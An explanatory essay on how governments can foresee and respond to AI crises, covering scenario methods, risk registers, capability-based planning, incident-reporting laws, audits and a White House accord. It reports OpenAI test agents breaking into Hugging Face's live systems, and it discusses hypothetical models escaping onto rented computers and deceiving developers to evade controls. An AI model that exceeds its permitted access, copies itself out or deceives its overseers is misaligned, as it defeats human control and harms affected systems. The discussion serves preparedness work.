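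Testing a policy in all five scenarios can reveal a weakness that officials would otherwise miss. Suppose a minister wants to make AI safe by inspecting three large companies. The plan might work in "AI Disrupts the Workforce", but it would fail in the "Wild West", which has too many developers to inspect. GO-Science also found some measures that seemed helpful in every scenario, including better AI skills and more international cooperation.

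But the method mostly rearranges uncertainties that experts have already named. If none of the 27 uncertainties covers the most important fact about 2030, that fact won't appear in any of the 32 combinations. The staff also added some "wildcards" (more radical outcomes), but somebody had to think of those too. Asking experts to remove implausible combinations makes the scenarios easier to take seriously, but it may also remove the future that would have surprised everyone.

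The scenarios can also go out of date quickly, as GO-Science warned. By late 2026, AI had advanced too fast for "AI Disappoints" to look like a good description of 2030. Including it wasn't a mistake, since nobody could be sure in January 2024 how fast AI would advance. But an official who still gives all five scenarios equal attention is wasting some of her time.

### When a good story seems likely

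Detailed stories can mislead people about what is probable. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution think tank, criticises what it calls "futurethink", the use of fictional scenarios to make predictions about AI and other new technologies.

They explain that people often judge a story to be more likely when it has more detail, although each detail makes it less likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that terrorists will set off a radioactive bomb in an American city in the next ten years. If there is a one in 20 chance that they would choose Atlanta, and a one in seven chance that they would do it on a Tuesday, the chance of a Tuesday bomb in Atlanta is:

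0.01 × 1/20 × 1/7 ≈ 0.00007

That is about 0.007%, yet a reader who can picture the street corner may find the attack easier to believe in.

This is awkward for dark speculation, which relies on detailed stories. If the underwriters estimate the probability of the exact story, they will get a number close to zero. They could instead estimate the probability of a radioactive bomb in any city, but that is much vaguer than the story they have read. A sensible compromise might be to use the details to find ways to prevent an attack, and to estimate the probability of the whole class of attacks separately. The agency would then have to avoid counting the same class twice when it wrote another story about a bomb in Chicago.

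Fear makes the problem worse, because people who are frightened by an outcome tend to ignore how unlikely it is, according to research that Montgomery and Nelson describe. They cite the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials were supposed to treat a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, and blame it for the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons. Reporters were asking Rumsfeld about those weapons when he talked about unknown unknowns.

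Scenarios can even make a disaster more likely. Montgomery and Nelson report that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios that RAND produced in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for one led the US to keep weapons ready to launch at very short notice, which increased the risk of an accidental war. An AI agency that thought only about one spectacular catastrophe could make a similar mistake, for example by giving an automated defence system the power to act on an alarm before anyone could check it.

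People may also fail to act on a danger they have imagined. Montgomery and Nelson point out that the FBI and the aviation regulator had received warnings about terrorists using aircraft as weapons before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the official inquiry blamed on a failure of imagination. Both agencies did nothing because they "found the plot highly unlikely", mistakenly treating a small probability as zero.

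Montgomery and Nelson want governments to keep using scenarios. They think it is better to examine imaginary futures openly than to let familiar ones shape decisions unnoticed. They recommend using a variety of scenarios, involving technical experts, and changing as little about the world as possible in each one. Scenario writers shouldn't assume, for instance, that an army adopts AI instantly and without mistakes.

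That last piece of advice has a drawback. In 2020 Montgomery and Nelson said that scenarios should avoid relying on machine-learning methods that didn't exist yet. A planner who followed this rule would have left out the reasoning models that arrived four years later. A government that insists more strictly on plausibility will have fewer foolish scenarios to read, but it will also miss more real surprises.

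### The technological horizon

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar suggests a different way to decide which futures are worth studying. He argues that people should look as far as the "technological horizon", the limit of the futures we can understand reasonably well from what we know about today's AI and society.

Within the horizon, Lazar wants people to ask conditional questions instead of making predictions. They can ask what would happen if AI agents could soon do most office work, even if nobody knows whether agents will be able to. Because a few large technology companies own the platforms everyone uses, Lazar thinks the agents would tend to give those companies more power. He means this as a warning rather than a forecast, since governments or the companies still have time to do something about it.

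Lazar has good reasons to distrust predictions. Writers expected the internet to trap everyone in political echo chambers, and later expected AI-generated content to destroy democracy on its own. Both predictions turned out to be too simple because the writers looked at what the technology could do and gave too little thought to how people would use it.

Lazar's main success story is algorithmic bias. Researchers showed that machine-learning systems could discriminate against minorities, and developed ways to reduce the problem. Lazar says the harm has so far been smaller than readers of the research might have feared, and he gives the researchers much of the credit. This is plausible, but a sceptic could say the fears were exaggerated from the start, and nobody can observe how much harm there would have been without the research. The researchers also studied some systems that companies were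 already selling, so part of their achievement was noticing a harm early rather than foreseeing it.

The most worrying futures could lie beyond the horizon. Lazar thinks transformative AI probably falls within it, even though its abilities are hard to imagine now. He expects that such AI will probably work in much the same way as current systems, and that it will probably arrive in a society that still looks a lot like ours. He accepts that if either assumption is wrong, there isn't much point in trying to work out the effects of transformative AI in advance.

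The second reason seems weaker than the first. If AI changes society quickly before it becomes transformative, transformative AI will arrive in a world that is already unfamiliar. A government can partly deal with this by repeating the foresight exercise every year, since people can foresee more as they learn more. But if the most important changes all come within a few months, an annual exercise will be too slow.

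### Has foresight improved decisions?

It is hard to find out whether foresight works. The UK government's *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) says there is "a limited evidence base" on its impact, even though governments and companies have used foresight for decades. Most available case studies describe how a particular project or team used it. These can show that officials found an exercise interesting, but not that they made better decisions because of it.

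People who do foresight professionally have noticed the lack of evaluation. In January 2021 the Association of Professional Futurists set up a 24-person group to improve how the field evaluates itself, and said the field had been slow to investigate its own work systematically. The OECD's *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight* lists the neglect of evaluation among the obstacles to using foresight in government. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of studies that evaluate scenarios, calls for more evidence.

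People have clearly learned useful lessons from some exercises. In 2001 American officials and experts took part in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack. According to Montgomery and Nelson, it showed that policymakers didn't understand biological attacks well and had few options, that hospitals couldn't take many extra patients, and that state and federal governments would get in each other's way. Most of these lessons would apply to other epidemics too. But smallpox was already a known danger, and officials would still have to fix the problems the exercise exposed, for example by adding hospital beds.

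Even good foresight may never reach the person who needs it. The OECD paper mentions reports that reach decision-makers too late, short-term thinking, and a shortage of people with the right skills. The foreword to a report by Bert George, a professor who studies public strategy, criticizes governments for setting up futures units and then leaving them isolated from the people who plan and manage policy. A futures unit might describe an AI danger accurately in March, and the minister might still approve a policy in June that ignores it.

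A government could fairly cheaply collect better evidence on whether writing scenarios helps people foresee AI's dangers. It could ask one team to write AI scenarios and another to list dangers without any special method, giving both the same time and information. It would then seal both teams' work for three years. After that, independent judges could count how many of the surprises AI had actually caused each team had described, and how many false alarms each had raised. The judges would have to decide beforehand how close a match had to be, because otherwise they could count almost anything as a match.

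Researchers might get an answer sooner by using AI. A language model has little information about events after its training data ends, so researchers could ask an old model to list dangers that AI might pose, then compare the list with what happened next. This would test how well a model can identify dangers in advance rather than how well officials can, and the researchers would have to avoid steering it towards answers they already knew.

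## How can a government prepare without predicting the crisis?

From 2008 until 2020, an influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register, the public version of the government's list of possible emergencies. When a pandemic came, it was COVID-19 instead, and the government's plans fitted it badly. Heather Hallett, a retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic, explains why in the inquiry's first publication, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024).

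The 2019 assessment behind the register contained two scenarios for infectious disease. In the influenza scenario, 32.8 million people fell ill and 820,000 died. In the other, which officials based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, a new disease made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. No scenario covered a disease other than influenza spreading through the whole country.

Scientists had considered the possibility of such a pandemic, though. In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X", an unknown future pathogen, to its list of research priorities. Hallett rejects the claim, made to the inquiry by several government bodies, that COVID-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan". The pandemic wasn't an unknown unknown for everyone, but it was missing from the government's own list, so it is a reasonable test of whether preparing for listed dangers helps with an unlisted one.

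### What carried over to COVID-19

Some preparations did help. Officials had drafted a bill of emergency powers for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed in March 2020. Scientists also had a few "hibernated" studies, research plans written in advance and kept ready for an outbreak. The government had committed about £3.8 million to nine of these since 2009. It expects to have spent more than £376 billion because of COVID-19, roughly 100,000 times as much.

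Preparations for a different crisis helped Britain respond to COVID-19. In 2019 the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff, learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines in case Britain left the European Union without a deal. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the inquiry that this work had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic.

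Dowden was defending his own government's record, and the same work had drawn people away from pandemic planning. The board in charge of influenza readiness did not meet for a year. By June 2020, officials had not fully acted on 14 of the 22 lessons from a large influenza exercise in 2016, though Hallett points out that this work was running late anyway. Even so, the extra staff were useful in an emergency they had not been hired for.

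Protective equipment is a mixed case. The health department's most senior civil servant said Britain never ran out nationally, but some hospitals and care homes went short. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, said it was difficult to get supplies out of the stockpiles quickly.

The pandemic strategy itself was almost useless. Officials described the approach as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but the 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. It was a plan to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Ministers virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

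Britain also had no way to test or trace people on a large scale. Its system for dangerous new diseases could handle a few hundred cases, and its new treatment centres for airborne ones had eight beds in total. Officials had begun to study how East Asian countries ran quarantines, but paused the work because they had too much else to do. They had no framework for assessing border controls either.

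Britain had never built most of these, so their absence in 2020 doesn't show that capacity for one disease is useless against another. South Korea is a better test. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, it added hospital beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It used them to find and isolate people with COVID-19 in early 2020, so the capacity did carry over, although only to a related virus.

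### Was influenza the wrong forecast?

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., August 2026) uses Britain's influenza plans to warn against preparing for a single scenario. It says the plans failed because nobody had anticipated that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

That can't be the whole explanation. Hallett's table of past pandemics records widespread infection without symptoms in all five influenza pandemics since 1918, so planners who thought only about influenza still had reason to expect it. Hancock told the inquiry that assuming nobody could stop the virus was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong disease. He had been health secretary for 18 months before the pandemic, so it suited him to blame a doctrine he had inherited. But he has a point, because an official who correctly predicted a coronavirus and still assumed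 that nobody could stop it would have seen little reason to build mass testing.

The planners therefore made two mistakes. A better forecast would have corrected their reliance on a single pandemic scenario, but not their focus on what the disease would do to the country instead of what the government could do about it.

### Decision making under deep uncertainty

Mengesha and colleagues call the usual approach "predict-then-act". Officials rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. The main alternative is decision making under deep uncertainty, which researchers developed in the 2000s for when experts can't agree on the odds. American defence planners, bank supervisors and Dutch flood engineers have all used versions of it. They look for actions that work well enough in many futures, even if those actions aren't the best in any one.

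Robust Decision Making, a version that researchers at RAND helped to develop, goes roughly like this:

1. Propose some plans.
2. Test each plan against many possible futures, without first deciding how likely each future is.
3. Find the futures in which the plan fails badly.
4. Change the plan to deal with those failures, and test it again.
5. Agree on signposts, which are observations that would be a reason to change course later.

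A Dutch town, for example, might build a sea wall on foundations strong enough for a taller one, and agree to raise the wall once the sea has risen by 30 centimetres. The town doesn't have to know when that will happen.

A little arithmetic shows when flexibility is worth having. Suppose a specialised plan prevents 90% of the damage if the predicted crisis comes and 10% if a different one does. A flexible plan prevents 50% either way. If *p* is the chance that the prediction is right, the two plans are equally good when:

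0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.5

This gives a *p* of 50%. AI can go wrong in so many ways that hardly anyone could be that sure which crisis will come next. But the answer depends on how much the government gives up for flexibility. If the flexible plan prevents only 20% of the damage, the specialised plan is better whenever *p* is above 12.5%.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, applies the same idea to public bodies that use AI. He wants rules that remain usable whether AI progress slows down, continues or speeds up, with triggers agreed in advance for tighter controls. The proposal is sensible, but he hasn't tested it.

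AI companies' responsible scaling policies also rely on triggers, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that these policies cover only what the company will do. Somebody in government still has to check whether a model has crossed a threshold and know what to do if it has.

### What a risk register leaves out

A danger usually needs a likelihood to get onto a risk register. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published the rules for the 2019 assessment. A risk had to be a credible possibility within two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would happen in the next year. Hallett notes that the 2014 and 2016 assessments excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, which comes to the same annual figure:

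1/20,000 ÷ 5 = 1/100,000

The government has since extended the register's time horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept it at two years for malicious acts, according to Professional Security's *What experts say about risks*.

Mengesha and colleagues object that such limits exclude the new and uncertain risks that advanced AI poses. The time limit is probably a bigger obstacle than the probability cut-off. In 2022 the median strong forecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, or five times the cut-off. But the forecasters may have put most of the danger decades away. An official might also not accept their figure as evidence, and nobody can estimate the probability of a harm that nobody has imagined.

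A cut-off based only on likelihood also ignores how bad a disaster would be. Compare two risks:

1/200,000 × 10 million deaths = 50 expected deaths a year

1/1,000 × 1,000 deaths = 1 expected death a year

The first is 50 times worse on average, but its likelihood is below the cut-off, so it could be left off the list while the second stays on.

Officials can't plan for every scenario. Katharine Hammond, who ran the office responsible for the assessment, told the inquiry that her office didn't have the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios. But the Royal Academy of Engineering's 2021 *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* says likelihood should not be the main factor in setting priorities, because it is often so hard to assess, and Hallett agrees.

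Officials also tend to add a danger to a risk register after it has occurred. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers worldwide. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the July 2026 register added an outage of this kind. Still, officials can list a danger without knowing its cause. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) includes a pandemic from an "as-yet unknown" pathogen. Officials could likewise add the sudden failure of a widely used AI model.

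China's national emergency plan of February 2025 names AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The category of AI security incidents is broad enough to include harms nobody has thought of. China also handles any emergency in the same four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

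But listing a risk does not make a country ready for it, as Britain found with influenza. Zhang and colleagues think China's preparations for AI emergencies are underdeveloped, and that its AI rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want developers to adopt something like responsible scaling policies for particular dangers, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. They compare this to making buildings fire-resistant, and say they are less interested in fire escapes. Such policies might prevent some of the catastrophes people already fear, but plans for responding to an emergency are more useful when nobody knows what will cause it.

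### Planning around what a government can do

Capability-based planning starts from what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. American defence and homeland security planners have used it for years, and Mengesha and colleagues have adapted it to AI crises. They argue that these needs are easier to work out than the likelihood of the crisis. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Without estimating how likely that is, an official can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and which law would let that agency shut the computers down.

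The method has four steps:

1. **Collect varied scenarios.** Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks or accidents, and cyberattacks or failures. For each kind they picked three features with two possible values. A cyber crisis, for example, may be intended or unintended, the AI may be in few hands or many, and a human may or may not approve the decisive step. That makes eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2), and they looked for scenarios to cover them.
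2. **List response capabilities.** Each is one specific thing a government can do, made up of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. They listed 65.
3. **Rate each response capability against each scenario.** Raters decide whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
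4. **Apply a choice rule.** Under the "no regret" rule, a response capability counts in every scenario where it is relevant, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects. The best ones count in the most scenarios.

GO-Science's AI 2030 scenarios, by contrast, describe whole worlds and leave officials to work out what they would have to do in them. The combinations in the first step are meant to keep the scenarios varied. American homeland security planners once drew up a list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, but 12 of those were about terrorism, so the list was best suited to terrorism.

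Here is a made-up example with three response capabilities and three scenarios. "Help" is the score for effectiveness and "harm" is the score for side effects:

| | A model escapes onto rented computers | An engineered virus spreads | AI agents attack the power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring agencies and companies together | Help 2, harm 1 | Help 2, harm 1 | Help 2, harm 1 |
| Cut off computing power | Help 3, harm 2 | Not relevant | Help 2, harm 3 |
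| Test the whole population | Not relevant | Help 3, harm 1 | Not relevant |

A measure counts as "no regret" if it scores at least 2 for help and at most 2 for harm. Bringing people together passes in all three scenarios. Cutting off computing power passes only in the first. In the third, it would also shut down computers that hospitals rely on. Testing passes only in the second. A government that could take only one of these measures would choose to bring people together.

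But bringing people together won't stop a virus by itself. A stricter rule, "decisive only", counts a response capability only in scenarios where its help score is 3 and its harm score is at most 2. Under this rule, bringing people together passes in no scenario, and each of the other capabilities passes in one. The government has to choose between a capability that is fairly useful in every crisis and one that could end a single crisis.

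"No regret" is also a misleading name, because the rule doesn't account for price. A response capability gets the lowest harm score if its only downsides are the money and effort it takes, however expensive it is.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method only on a small scale. They rated 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. They describe their numbers as illustrative. The full table would cover 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, giving 1,820 cells with five ratings each.

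Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The exception was "decisive only", under which mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system passed in 32%, the highest figure. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments could start on coordination before they agree on how likely each crisis is or how cautious to be. They could choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check that officials know whom to call at AI companies and foreign regulators.

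This advice would cost little to follow and is probably good, but Britain's experience is a reason for caution. It had so many bodies responsible for pandemics that people at the inquiry called charts showing them "spaghetti diagrams". Hallett also wants a cabinet-level committee under the prime minister or deputy prime minister, rather than a single department, to take charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole of society. Coordination may also score well partly because it is hard to imagine a crisis in which it wouldn't help at least a little.

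The loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In one of them, the team judged 12 of the 13 response capabilities to be necessary. If a government had all 12, and each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that they would all work would be:

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28

So a government that was quite good at everything would still fail about 72% of the time. The pilot also suggests that governments would struggle to improvise in these crises. The team estimated the gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyber crises, for which governments already have some of the institutions they need.

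Nobody has lived through a crisis like this, though, so the ratings are informed guesses. Real responses also tend to weaken gradually rather than collapse when one part is missing. Britain had no mass testing in March 2020 and had to build it during the pandemic. The delay did harm, but the rest of the country's response could continue.

### Can written scenarios prepare anyone for unwritten ones?

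People wrote all of these scenarios, so a sceptic can object that they cover only crises that people can already imagine. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their choice of crises and features limits what anyone can find. They also preferred crises with a clear beginning, which leaves out most slow harms. The delusions that some people developed while talking to chatbots, for example, don't clearly fit any of their four kinds of crisis.

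The mix of scenarios also affects the scores, because each scenario counts equally. Leaving out probabilities therefore doesn't make the method neutral. For example, a response capability that is useful in eight of 28 scenarios scores 29%. If the team adds eight more scenarios of the same kind, the capability is useful in 16 of 36 and scores 44%, although the world is no more dangerous.

A scenario that never comes true can still be useful if it calls for some of the same preparations as the real crisis. For example, civil servants whom Britain hired to prepare for a no-deal exit from the European Union later helped it respond to COVID-19.

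Researchers can test how often this happens by setting aside one kind of crisis, choosing response capabilities for the others, and checking how well those capabilities would work in the one set aside. The pilot's ratings allow a rough version of this test. Nine of the 13 response capabilities were useful in the biological scenarios, and all nine were also useful in the loss-of-control scenarios. So a government that had planned only for biological crises would have had most of what it needed if it lost control of an AI system, but it would have lacked the other four capabilities, which were ways to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. In the scenario that needed 12 of the 13, it would have been missing at least three.

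This is rather like Britain in 2020, which had some useful staff and powers but no mass testing. The hidden-crisis test can show that a list of response capabilities is too short, but it can't show that the list is long enough, because somebody had already imagined the crisis.

People who plan for new diseases have an advantage because they know the main ways that infections spread. DHSC's *Written evidence submitted by Department of Health and Social Care (EMD0052)* lists five: through the air, by touch, in food or water, through insects and ticks, and through sex or blood. An unknown virus will almost certainly use at least one of them, so a government that can interrupt all five is partly prepared for viruses that nobody has seen. The UK government now also wants diagnostic tests that it can scale up to the whole population, whatever the disease.

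No equally good list exists for AI. The features that Mengesha and colleagues use come closest, because every crisis is either intended or unintended, so even one that nobody has imagined fits some category. But that category may be very broad. An unintended failure could be a model deleting hospital records or quietly giving bad advice to a million farmers, and a government would need very different things to deal with each.

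A government could still learn from AI's surprises by checking, after each one, whether dealing with it required anything missing from the government's list of response capabilities. If two of the last 20 surprises did, there is perhaps a 10% chance that the next one will too. This method is similar to the Good-Turing estimate but cruder, and it has some of the same weaknesses. But there are probably far fewer kinds of response than kinds of harm, so a list of responses is more likely to be nearly complete than a list of harms.

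## Can governments respond quickly enough once a problem appears?

Capability-based planning can give a government a good list of things to do in a crisis, but the list only helps if officials can get through it in time. Response works when:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

A reactive government of the kind Dean Ball favours does well only if this condition holds.

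In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jen Easterly, who ran America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, from 2021 to 2025, describes the break-in in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). The agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI didn't realise for several days that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face could deal with the agents without knowing whose they were, but if OpenAI had been the only one able to stop them, they would have had several more days to act.

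### What delay costs

Suppose that losses reach $1 million on day 3 and double every two days. There are 12 days between day 3 and day 15, which is enough for six doublings:

2^(12 ÷ 2) = 2^6 = 64

A government that acts on day 15 therefore faces losses of $64 million. If losses had grown by the same amount every day, they would have reached only $5 million. So speed matters most for harms that copy themselves or that people imitate, such as malicious software or a new kind of fraud. The doubling eventually stops, though, for example when malicious software runs out of computers to infect.

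Acting early also means acting on worse information. Suppose that on day 3 there is a one in ten chance that the alarm is real, and that officials will know for certain by day 15. Acting on day 3 costs *C*. If officials wait, there is a 10% chance that they will have to pay *C* anyway and suffer an extra $63 million in losses. The two choices are equally good when:

*C* = 0.1 × (*C* + $63 million)

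This gives a *C* of $7 million. Officials should therefore act on day 3 if that means suspending one product for a weekend at a cost of $2 million, but not if it means closing the country's payment system.

### Harms that are too fast, too permanent or too slow

Some harms happen too quickly for anyone to meet and decide on a response. Only a safeguard already running, such as an automatic limit on withdrawals, could have stopped the first four minutes of the Binance theft.

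Other harms are irreversible almost from the start, such as those from releasing a dangerous model that anyone can download. Officials may be too late even if they notice within an hour.

A government may have years to act on a gradual harm but never notice that it should. *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht's essay on AI politics, gives the example of consulting and software firms, which might hire slightly fewer people each year without any single month being bad enough to make headlines. Regular surveys could reveal the trend if someone thought to run them.

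Another way to meet the condition is to give people more time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable their models become, and cross each limit only after they have got better at understanding and monitoring AI. One measure would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but warns that loss has drawbacks. For instance, it doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its model much more dangerous.

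### Do the reporting laws help governments notice?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours. If losses double every two days, they grow 64-fold between 72 hours and 15 days, the same difference as before.

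But a company has to recognise an incident before it can report one. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from a determination that an incident has occurred. OpenAI took several days to find out that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

The definitions may be a bigger problem than the deadlines. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, four things count as critical safety incidents:

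- theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". It must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) shows that New York uses much the same definition.

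The laws probably wouldn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The Binance theft was large enough, but human hackers directed it. The laws also wouldn't cover delusions that develop in thousands of separate conversations. If a harm comes from a risk nobody could have foreseen, the company could argue that the risk was never legally "catastrophic", although it would still have to report a loss of control that killed someone.

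Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, governments can be required to report an outbreak partly because nobody expected it. Officials ask four questions about an outbreak, including whether it is serious and whether it is unusual or unexpected. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing the outbreak. An AI law could similarly require a short report whenever a model does something serious that its developer can't explain.

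The state laws may also cover the wrong models. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. But Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, California's law and Anthropic's figure both count later training as well as the original run. Anthropic would still have to report incidents involving any model above the threshold, but California only encourages reports about the others.

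After a company files a report, the right people still have to see it. California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws, which protects trade secrets but gives outside researchers less information. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's office may choose to pass reports to other agencies, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. To speed up sharing, Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states send the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

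Both states also require large developers to send officials quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. These summaries could alert officials to a danger before anyone is hurt, but a developer that discovers a danger the day after filing could wait three months to report it. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would go further by making developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

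### Whistleblowers and auditors

An employee who is worried about a danger can alert a regulator right away, without waiting for the company to decide whether it has had an incident. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This part of the law applies even to models below the computing threshold.

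However, it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. That is a serious gap for unforeseen dangers, because nobody knows which team will notice them first and the company may not have broken any law. Winter and Bullock want Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report substantial and specific dangers even if nothing illegal has happened.

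Audits are slower. If an auditor visits once a year, a problem that starts on a random day will begin six months before the next visit, on average. But an audit can establish whether a company has the alarms and procedures it claims to have, which affect how fast it will notice the next problem. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual outside audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

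Auditors may also learn things that they can't tell the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

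Auditors who stay inside a company could notice problems much sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. They would check safety practices and report incidents.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the White House announced some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

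| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

In early December neither deadline had arrived. The pledges were still voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. The auditors had no set date to finish their work, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract.

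The controls are meant to ensure that models don't access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This commitment is the most promising part for addressing unforeseen harms, because a company can watch for unexpected access without knowing what harm would follow, as long as it has a good record of what its models normally do. With such a control, OpenAI might have learned about its agents on the first day.

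### Radical optionality

Noticing a problem doesn't help much if nobody in government understands it or has the power to act. Winter and Bullock propose building this capacity now while holding off on heavy regulation, a plan they call "radical optionality." Their proposals include reporting rules, better government testing of models, stronger security at AI labs, and easier hiring of experts. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency.

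The "radical" part is how much they would spend. They argue that the stakes of transformative AI are so high that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost of almost any realistic measure. Like other arguments without a limit, this one doesn't help a government choose what to fund. A thousand proposals might each have a 5% chance of helping, and a government that can't fund all of them still has to compare them with each other and with other spending, such as hospitals.

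Winter and Bullock say governments have to start early because recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible laws take years. This is clearly true of many laws. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass. Testing can be quicker. Britain announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, turned it into an institute that November, and published test results for several models in May 2024. But the institute had plenty of money, and it depended on companies' cooperation because Parliament had given it no power to demand access or block a release. So a rich government can probably hire good testers in about a year, but may need much longer to give them authority.

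To keep laws from going out of date, Winter and Bullock want legislators to let an agency define terms such as "frontier model" and update the definitions regularly. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it is poorly suited to updating a number that needs changing every year. Under SB 53, California's technology department must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. If the department proposes a new threshold in January 2027 and legislators pass it in an ordinary bill that summer, the change would take effect in January 2028.

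An agency can't update rules that are fixed in law. The EU's AI Office has wide freedom to decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", but the AI Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether somebody who modifies a model has made a new one and taken on all the duties that follow. Giving agencies more freedom would help, though Winter and Bullock acknowledge that it would somewhat reduce democratic control.

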